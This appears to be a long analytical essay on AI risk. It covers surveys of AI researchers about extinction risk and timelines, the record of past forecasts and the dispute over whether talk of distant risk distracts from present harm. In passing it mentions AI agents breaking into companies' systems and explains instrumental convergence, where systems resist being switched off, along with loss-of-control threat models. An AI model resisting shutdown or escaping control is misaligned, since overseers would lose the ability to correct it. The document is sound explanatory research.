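AI clearly does not meet the conditions about capital, size and competition between states. The columnist may be too confident that all five were necessary, since one success isn't enough to tell which of its features mattered. It is also early to call the halt a success. Researchers have held back for less than two years from work they thought would take at least ten, so nobody has yet had to give up a mirror bacterium they were close to making.

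### What case histories leave out

People choose case histories after they know the outcome, which distorts the lessons they draw. Suppose experts dismiss 100 alarming or ambitious claims and are right about 95 of them. The five mistakes will become famous, and someone who learns about dismissals from history books will think that experts are nearly always wrong. Rutherford's remark is one of these mistakes. In 1989 most physicists rejected a claim that two chemists had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. The physicists were right, but hardly anyone cites the case as a lesson about expert judgement.

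In the introduction to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, the editors explain that they gave every author the same seven questions and sent the chapters to reviewers. These steps make the accounts more accurate and easier to compare, but they do not make the selection of cases representative. A fair estimate of how often warnings are sound would need a list of warnings compiled before the outcomes were known.

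Successful precautions are hard to judge because when they work, there is often nothing to see. Scientists can sometimes get around this by measuring the cause of the harm as well as the harm itself. After governments restricted the chemicals that destroy ozone, researchers could measure how far those chemicals declined in the air and calculate how much thinner the ozone layer would otherwise have become. Nobody had a comparable model of what would happen to the world's computers in 2000. People who take precautions against a distant danger can make their work easier to judge later by first writing down what they expect to happen without it and what result would show they were wrong.

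## What surveyed AI researchers say about working on the risk today

Both sides of the dispute about AI have claimed that the researchers agree with them. Etzioni based his claim on a single question, which he sent in 2016 to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a title given for long and distinguished work in the field. He asked when they thought people would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never.

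Etzioni added the last two groups together and presented the total, 92.5 per cent, as evidence that experts did not see a threat. But, as Dafoe and Russell objected, he had asked only about timing. Fellows who expected superintelligence in 40 years had to give the same answer as those who expected it in 400, whether they dreaded it or looked forward to it. Only the 20 fellows who answered "never", a quarter of those who replied, had given a reason to think the danger would not come.

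Finding out whether researchers support early work also requires asking them whether the danger is real and whether work on it is worth doing yet.

### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked both. It invites people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals to take part, and it has repeated many questions word for word since its 2016 survey.

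| Round | Where the researchers had published | Number of respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two conferences | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | Two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | Five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | Five conferences and a journal | 1,580 | 10% |

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of the method in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers the 2023 round. To keep the survey short, they gave each person a random selection of the questions, so the number of answers differs between results. As in 2016, they also varied the wording between groups.

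The latest results, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. The researchers had answered more than 18 months earlier, well before AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports that the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake.

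### An important problem, though not a more valuable one to work on

Three of the questions concern Russell's 2014 argument that a system pursuing a stated objective will often push everything the objective leaves out to an extreme if doing so helps even slightly. Its owner then gets "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The argument generalizes Wiener's bottle factory example. Grace's team showed respondents a version of it, then asked whether it pointed at an important problem, how hard the problem was, and how valuable it was to work on it today, the last two compared with other problems in AI.

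*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the answers from the 2016 round. In each row of this table, the five possible answers run from lowest to highest.

| Question in 2016 | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important? (from "not a real problem" to "among the most important problems in the field") | 11% | 19% | 31% | 34% | 5% |
| Hard? (from much easier than other problems to much harder) | 7% | 19% | 42% | 23% | 10% |
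| Valuable to work on today? (from much less than other problems to much more) | 22% | 41% | 28% | 7% | 1% |

Of the researchers surveyed in 2016, 70 per cent thought the problem was at least moderately important, but 63 per cent thought work on it was less valuable than work on other problems. Most therefore rejected the idea that Russell had invented the danger, and most agreed with Ng that there were better things to do that year.

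AI researchers surveyed in 2023 took the problem more seriously than those surveyed earlier. Grace and colleagues found that 41 per cent called it very important and another 13 per cent put it among the most important in the field, a total of 54 per cent, up from 39. The share who thought it harder or much harder than other problems rose from 33 to 57 per cent. The 2023 team invited authors from more places than before, but this did not seem to affect opinion much. Respondents still did not generally think that working on the problem today was more valuable than working on other problems.

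People who cite these surveys often stop at the first question, but the third bears on when to start. The answers to it don't favour those who warn of the risk, but they also support sceptics less than they first appear to, because respondents were comparing the problem with the rest of AI, including their own work. A cancer researcher may think her own field more valuable than the study of a rare infection and still want somebody to study the infection. Similarly, someone who rates work on AI risk slightly below the average AI project can accept the lead-time argument that some people should begin it.

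The answers about difficulty could support either starting now or waiting. If the problem is unusually hard, solving it will probably take longer, so work should start sooner. But researchers may also call a problem hard because nobody knows how to approach it, in which case a year of work today might achieve very little. Nobody asked respondents to explain their answers. Some may have thought it was too early to work on the problem, while others may have thought the work would never succeed or that ordinary progress would solve the problem.

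### More safety research, without a slowdown

Support was much stronger on a separate question, which asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. When Grace and colleagues asked this in 2023, 70 per cent of 1,329 respondents said more or much more. In the 2024 round the figure was 72 per cent, according to Portfolio.

The team defined safety research very broadly, which may help explain why this result seems to conflict with the lukewarm answers about Russell's problem. The definition covered any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than increasing capabilities. Research on long-term existential risk was only one of the examples, which also included making algorithms easier to interpret, proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, and studying policies that would spread the benefits of AI. Some respondents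 saw a version that also mentioned bias in AI models, and they answered in much the same way. A researcher who cares only about discriminatory hiring software could therefore have honestly answered "much more".

The 70 per cent figure is good evidence that researchers think the field neglects safety in general, but much weaker evidence that they want more people to work on the risk of machines escaping human control.

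The respondents also disagreed about whether AI progress should slow down. Grace and colleagues asked them what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 35 per cent chose a slower pace and 38 per cent a faster one. A year later, 34 per cent chose each, and 29 per cent chose the current speed, though the share who wanted progress to be much slower had risen from 5 to 9 per cent. Many researchers evidently want more safety work without a slowdown, which is close to the truce that Alexander described in 2015.

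A newer poll found somewhat more support for restraint. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, says that almost 40 per cent of 103 AI researchers told the news site Cybernews in October 2026 that development of the most advanced systems should slow down. About 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and only 8 per cent found this not at all plausible. The poll was online and had only 103 respondents, so it can't show that opinion has changed since 2024.

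### The chance of extinction

The most quoted results are estimates of how likely AI is to destroy humanity. In 2023 Grace and colleagues put three versions of the question to different random groups of researchers. All three asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a respondent could give a high number while expecting people to survive without any power over their future.

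| Cause and period in the 2023 question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The first two rows cannot both be right. Losing control of AI is only one way AI might cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The groups were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The second wording probably made the outcome feel more likely by giving people a definite story to imagine.

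In December 2024 the median answer to the first version was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. Portfolio reports a mean of 18.3 per cent, which was only about two percentage points higher than before. A modest change of opinion can double the median in this way because people asked for a number like this tend to choose a round one, such as 1, 5 or 10, and the median moves from 5 to 10 as soon as half of them say 10 or more. Across all three versions in 2024, 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

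Publicity doesn't seem to have driven these answers, at least between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In those fourteen months ChatGPT appeared, two open letters warned of catastrophe, and extinction by AI became front-page news. If researchers were just responding to the publicity, their estimates should have risen sharply, but the mean answer to the first version only went from 15.7 to 16.2 per cent. On a related question, about how good or bad the long-run effect of HLMI would be, the mean chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 per cent. The comparison is rough, because only 149 people had answered the first version in 2022.

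The researchers also disagree widely, which averages don't show. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that in the 2024 round a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1 per cent or less and another quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. He concludes that outsiders can usually trust experts who agree, but that this field "can't agree on anything". One of his readers replied that a 2 per cent chance of extinction and a 17 per cent chance call for very similar policies. The reader is right about cheap measures such as funding research, but a measure that demands more sacrifice, such as a long ban, might be worth it at 17 per cent and not at 2.

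Another reader noted that some of the low estimates may assume governments will step in. A sceptic who cites such an estimate to argue that governments should do nothing is arguing against the action the estimate depends on.

### Why the experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on their beliefs and their knowledge of safety research to find the source of these differences. The experts fell broadly into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost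 any goal.

The experts who knew least about these ideas were the least worried. People who warn of the risk can take this as a sign that sceptics haven't studied the argument they reject. Grace and colleagues similarly found that people who had thought more about the risk gave higher estimates of it.

But the cause may run the other way, since people who already find a danger plausible read more about it. A vocabulary test also favours people in the circle that coined the terms, because a researcher may understand why a machine would resist being switched off without knowing the name for it. To separate these explanations, somebody would have to pick researchers at random, teach them the arguments and the best replies, and see whether their opinions changed.

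Field's result still matters for interpreting the larger surveys. Someone can publish a paper on computer vision without being an expert on whether a future system could escape control. If many respondents barely knew the arguments, their answers, whether worried or not, are partly first impressions.

### A panel on the next five years

All these surveys are about a distant or undated danger. In late 2025, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked experts about the near future. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts from several countries rated 24 risks, from false information to weapons. In this Delphi study, the experts answered the same questions over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing what the others said.

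The experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if everyone carried on as usual. The five they expected to do the most severe harm were dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information.

An event counted as "catastrophic" here if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, a far milder definition than in the AI Impacts surveys. The world would recover from a $100 billion loss, so these figures are not estimates of extinction risk.

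The figures are also hard to combine. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. But the risks are not independent, since competition between developers could lead to the release of a dangerous capability that somebody then uses in a cyberattack. If the risks overlapped completely, the total might be little more than 10 per cent. The experts rated the risks one at a time, so their answers are consistent with a very wide range of totals.

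The panel also judged that the general public and people who use AI are the most vulnerable, and that the developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies have the most responsibility. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines responsibility to include how far somebody "should proactively lead or initiate efforts to address the risk", so these experts thought companies and governments should take the lead, which goes further than asking for more research.

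### Who replied, and how the questions shaped the answers

Eighty-five per cent of the people invited to the 2023 AI Impacts survey did not take part, and researchers who do not care about the risks of AI may be less likely to open a survey about its future. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Grace's 2024 summary of the results, raised this objection.

The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large such an effect could be. Before the discussion began, people who had chosen to attend an event on existential risk answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. On average, they put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' mean. Self-selection aside, the Harvard question was also worded slightly differently, offered ranges instead of asking for a number,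 and was asked more than two years later.

AI Impacts chose whom to invite, which limits self-selection but doesn't remove it. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about traits the team could look up, but it can't rule out a difference in opinion between people who replied and people of the same background who didn't.

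A rough calculation shows how much non-response could matter. In 2023, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. If the 85 per cent of invited researchers who did not reply were only half as likely to say so, the share among everyone invited would be (0.15 × 38) + (0.85 × 19), or about 22 per cent, which is much lower but still more than one in five.

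The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that surveys like these may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey team thought it had probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences the survey draws on.

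Question wording is a more serious problem for the extinction estimates than the response rate. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI, and those first shown examples of very unlikely events with their odds gave estimates almost a million times lower. They hope that researchers, who are used to numbers, would be less easily swayed, and they point out that people who had thought about the risk gave higher estimates. They also concede that their respondents have no special skill in forecasting and that the answers vary so widely that many must be far from the truth. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four different questions about extinction or a similar outcome all produced medians of 5 or 10 per cent in 2023. The answers were consistent, but all four questions asked for a percentage without giving examples of small risks, so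 they could share the same distortion.

The questions about Russell's problem avoid this flaw, because respondents can call a problem important without choosing between 5 per cent and 0.00001 per cent. They are biased in another way, because respondents read a case for taking the problem seriously just before they answered, but no reply to it. Still, comparing technical problems in AI is much closer to these researchers' work than estimating the odds of extinction. Their views on the problem's importance, its difficulty and the value of working on it today therefore deserve more weight than the percentages that made the headlines.

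### The claim that only outsiders worry

In the 2024 round, 51 per cent of the 1,489 researchers who answered a question about extinction put its chance at 10 per cent or more. That is about 760 people with recent papers at the field's leading conferences or in its leading journal, which is enough to refute the claim that only outsiders worry, regardless of the survey's response rate.

Some of the researchers who are worried also work at the companies building the most advanced systems. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind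 put it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

It would also be an overstatement to say that AI researchers as a body are alarmed about extinction. When asked in 2024 which scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, 83 per cent of respondents chose the spread of false information, and 46 per cent chose a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions another study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers described their main worry in their own words, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. A researcher can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about fake videos from day to day.

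Many researchers also share the sceptics' low opinion of public debate. Of the 671 respondents Grace and colleagues asked in 2023, 55 per cent said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. In the same survey, the typical respondent gave AI at least a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction or something comparably bad.

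## How predictions about distance have fared

Ng and Etzioni both forecast that dangerous AI was distant, and enough time has passed to check some forecasts of that kind. Etzioni's has held up so far. None of the 80 fellows who answered his 2016 survey expected superintelligence within ten years, and it had not arrived when those ten years ended in the autumn of 2026. Few researchers would dispute that. Playtech reports that only 5.9 per cent of respondents to the Cybernews poll in October 2026 thought superintelligence already existed. Most of the fellows expected it to take more than 25 years, and nobody can check that before 2041.

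### The shrinking wait for HLMI

AI Impacts has asked about HLMI in all four rounds of its survey. Its researchers fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves into one combined forecast. The first two dates in this table come from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), the third from Grace and colleagues, and the last from Portfolio.

| Asked in | Even chance of HLMI by | Years away |
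|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected wait fell by 27 years in only eight years. Most of the change came after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The predicted date had hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, and Grace and colleagues later recalculated the 2022 figure as 2060, which makes that change even smaller.

Question wording strongly affects these dates, but it doesn't explain the fall. In 2023, respondents who named a year for each probability put HLMI 17 years away, and those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. Even 34 years is less than the previous year's combined forecast.

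It is harder to tell whether the respondents had good reason to change their minds. Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 individual tasks in 2022 and 2023, and the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, with eleven moving later. ChatGPT may have persuaded researchers that one system could do many things, a change that wouldn't show up in answers about individual tasks. It may also have changed researchers' mood more than their knowledge.

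Since HLMI has not arrived, the series shows only that opinion has changed. It does not show that opinion will keep changing in the same direction, because three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance.

Ng's "hundreds or thousands of years" now looks extreme, since 2042 is only 27 years after his interview. He was talking about evil AI, not HLMI, but his reason was that human-level AI needed significantly different algorithms. He may have been right about that, but he was wrong to assume that new algorithms would take a long time to arrive. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared two years after the interview.

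Many researchers no longer assume that artificial general intelligence is distant if it needs a fundamental breakthrough. In the Cybernews poll, 52 per cent thought it needed one, while 66 per cent thought it already existed or would within five years, so at least 18 per cent held both views.

### Every task and every job

In the 2024 round, respondents who were asked about every human occupation, a different group from those asked about HLMI, gave 2098 as the date for an even chance, 56 years later than the date for HLMI. A machine that can do every task can also do every job, so at least one of the two dates must be badly wrong, but the answers don't show which.

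Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about HLMI included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered about occupations had just thought about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon may remind people of difficulties they overlook when they read "every task". Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about feasibility.

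Neither side can simply choose the date that suits it, whether 2098 for sceptics or 2042 for people who want quick action. The forecast for occupations has also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 round to 2116 a year later and then to 2098, which is still much sooner than Ng's figure of hundreds of years.

The disagreement is also much smaller at the early end of the range, which matters most for deciding when to prepare. In 2023 the combined forecasts gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10 per cent chance of full automation of occupations by 2037. Those dates are ten years apart, while the dates for a 50 per cent chance are 69 years apart.

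### Tasks named in advance

The 2016 survey avoids the hindsight that distorts case histories because AI Impacts chose its 32 tasks before anyone knew which would be done first. As with the questions about HLMI, half of the respondents gave years and half gave probabilities, including the probability that a task would be feasible within ten years, a period that ended in 2026. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to.

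| Task in the 2016 survey | Even odds after | Chance within ten years | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 50 years | 5% | Partly achieved |
| Match the best contestants in the Putnam competition | 35 years | 5% | Achieved |
| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | 7 years | 25% | Achieved |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 5.5 years | 55% | Missed its expected date |

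The Putnam is a mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best human contestant scored 90. DeepSeek ran the test itself, long after the contest, so conditions were not equal. But the margin was wide, and the result came after nine years rather than the predicted 35.

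The forecast about theorems is harder to judge. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that Alpöge released no ordinary paper, only code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zvi's *AI #196* reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines and that Anthropic later used Claude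 to cut it to 76,000.

Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis. It took three years, with help from the mathematician Alpöge. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof, and the Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize.

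The 2016 question was about a different milestone, a machine that proves such theorems "routinely and autonomously" and also thinks of the theorems to prove. Riemann thought of this theorem and Alpöge chose the direction, so this proof alone does not meet the milestone. But the 50-year forecast already looks much too long.

The forecast for laundry, by contrast, was too early. Respondents gave even odds that robots would match a shop worker at folding clothes by about the start of 2022, yet those surveyed in 2023 still expected it to happen within the next ten years. Robotics companies have since filmed machines folding clothes, usually more slowly than a practised person. Even if a laboratory has matched a shop worker by now, it did so years after the expected date.

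The wording of a question can change how skilled a forecaster appears. AI Impacts randomly assigned people to one of two versions of a question about when AI would be able to write essays. Those asked for a number of years said seven, and ChatGPT appeared after about six and a half. Those asked for a probability gave only a 25 per cent chance of success within ten years. The first group looks accurate and the second looks too cautious.

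Each median also comes from few people. The 352 respondents each saw four of the 32 tasks, so about 44 people saw each task and about 22 saw each wording of it. Four tasks are enough to show that predictions erred in both directions, but too few to show which kind of error is more common.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that researchers persistently underestimate progress. In 2021, forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on two standard tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge, and AI experts were further off than the forecasters. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2 to 25 per cent within months of its release. But these are all written tests, on which machines have done especially well, and including physical tasks such as laundry would give a more mixed result.

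Smooth trends can also hide sudden gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how often such jumps occur and whether anyone can learn to predict them.

### Predictions that ran ahead of events

Sceptics can point to a long history of overconfidence. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. This is close to the definition of HLMI, and in 1985 no machine was anywhere near it. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

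These men were experts who had built programs that proved theorems in logic. They assumed that machines able to do what educated people find hard would soon manage what everyone finds easy, such as recognising and folding a shirt. Some respondents in 2016 seem to have made the same mistake in their predictions about folding laundry.

Forecasters who extrapolate from data can make such errors too. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population figures. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) mentioned this forecast a month before that date. The curve had fitted the past because the population had grown faster as it got larger. Then people began to have fewer children, a change that could not have been predicted from the earlier figures.

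Some of today's fastest AI forecasts rely on a similar feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that this loop could compress years of advances into months. Their co-authors include Hinton, Bengio and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, so this idea, like Simon's, has eminent support.

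### Forecasts for 2027

Three days before von Foerster's date, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published one of the fastest forecasts yet in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they expect 2027 to bring a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

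Their main evidence was an investigation of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check the report's account of what might stop the feedback.

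The same forecasters have changed their minds several times:

- In 2025 they published a scenario called *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Daniel Kokotajlo, its best-known author, already had a median of 2028 for an intelligence explosion, and that others on the team expected it later.
- That December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than their previous model had.
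- In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the scenario. They later raised this to about 75 per cent.
- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In November they found that even the fastest of the forecasts they had made with their model less than three months earlier had given less than a 4 per cent chance to the acceleration that METR's report implied.

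The forecasters deserve credit for making forecasts precise enough to grade and for publishing the grades. But a plan that works only if their latest date is right carries a large risk. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report.

Staff at AI companies also tend to expect fast progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 per cent of Anthropic's staff thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then. They may know more because they use models that nobody outside the company has seen. But people who expect AI to change the world soon are more likely to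 apply for a job at Anthropic.

### People who still expect a long wait

Many experts outside the companies disagree. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

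The definition was strict. A commercial system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The dates also apply only if the panel reaches agreement before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. Multiplying the median answers gives a rough idea of the overall forecast:

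- By 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20 per cent.
- By 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40 per cent.

Quoting 2050 without the condition therefore makes these experts sound more confident than they are. But even this cautious panel gave such a system about a one-in-five chance of arriving within 13 years.

So far, the panel's short-term forecasts look too slow. The experts predicted how long a software task the best AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person takes to do it. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so 84 per cent of the expected rise had already happened.

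The panel did not foresee how quickly mathematics would advance either. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports 2025 forecasts of the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The quarter of experts who expected the fastest progress gave 81 per cent, and the quarter who expected the slowest gave 30 per cent. If the Riemann proof stands, AI did this about a year after the forecasts. One event can't refute a forecast of 30 per cent, but the experts who expected the fastest progress clearly did better.

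During 2025, forecasters on the public website Metaculus also pushed back their median date for a first general AI system. In July 2026 the median was October 2032, much earlier than the panel's date, though Metaculus uses a different and less demanding definition.

Yann LeCun's doubts are more about the method than the date. He argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text and lack the understanding of the physical world that people and animals gain by watching and acting. The contrast between theorems and laundry gives him some support, since a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis but cannot fold a shirt does not have human-level intelligence in his sense. But a machine that is bad at physical tasks could still be dangerous, for example by breaking into computer systems, so the danger could be near even if LeCun is right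 about intelligence.

### Why bad forecasts do not favour waiting

Experts have expected some AI advances sooner than they came, as Simon did, and others later, as with the Putnam. The best correction is therefore to keep roughly the same central date and allow a wider range around it. Moving every forecast later or earlier would make sense only if the errors had all been in the same direction.

Suppose a forecaster expects a dangerous system in 20 years, and a protection would take ten years to develop. If the possible arrival dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years, the system has about a 2 per cent chance of arriving before the protection. If she doubles the standard deviation to ten years because her past forecasts were wrong, that chance rises to 16 per cent. A sceptic can fairly point out that the chance of the system taking more than 30 years rises by the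 same amount. But if the system arrives early, there will be no protection against it, whereas if it arrives late, some people will have worked on the protection sooner than they needed to.

Wider uncertainty can also make lateness less likely. If the protection took 30 years and the central estimate stayed at 20, the same change would lower the chance of being late from 98 to 84 per cent. That improvement is still no reason to postpone the work.

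Poor forecasts are a better argument against plans that depend on one date. In his November post, Zvi rejects plans that need more time than 2027 allows, and plans that assume everything happens in 2027 and have no fallback. A research group that expects its first useful result in 2035 fails the first test, and one that spends all its money by the end of 2027 fails the second.

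## Experiments on whether talk of distant risk distracts from present harm

The distraction argument would need an answer even if every forecaster agreed on a date for dangerous AI. Attention, money and legislative time are limited, and the argument's supporters say that talk of extinction uses them up while AI is already harming people. They also say it lets companies choose the subject of debate.

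The computer scientist Timnit Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, wrote that effective altruism was driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to spread harmful systems. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about extinction. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking for a pause. Gebru and three co-authors replied within days in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute she had founded. They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and they wanted the people most affected to have a say, including gig workers, artists and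 the workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering what AI systems produce.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the site of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning. They argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. In their view, if the company leaders who signed the statement thought present systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, those leaders should have shut down their data centres. Since the leaders had not, they presumably thought the danger was some way off, so more urgent harms should come first.

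This reasoning has two weak points. A company leader may see a danger and carry on because he expects his rivals to. According to the lead-time argument, a distant harm can also require urgent work. But Lazar and colleagues also asked why anyone should trust people to handle future AI if they will not deal with the AI they already have. That question is just as relevant now that some of the warnings concern the next few years.

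*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) puts more weight on who is speaking. Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist, told the University of Washington that most people in the technology industry do not have to worry about a biased algorithm refusing them a job, a loan or parole. She was most concerned about "what's not being said and where the spotlight isn't". The paper supports this with a count showing that industry authors produced 71 per cent more academic publications on AI ethics than academics did between 2014 and 2022. That is a reason to worry about industry's influence, but extinction only became a mainstream topic in 2023, so talk of it can hardly have caused the imbalance.

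None of these writers wants to forbid discussion of distant risk. Jecker and colleagues want people to take existential risk seriously alongside other concerns, and to treat AI consistently with nuclear weapons and climate change. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) also accept that long-term risks matter, but think that extreme positions on both sides undermine AI governance.

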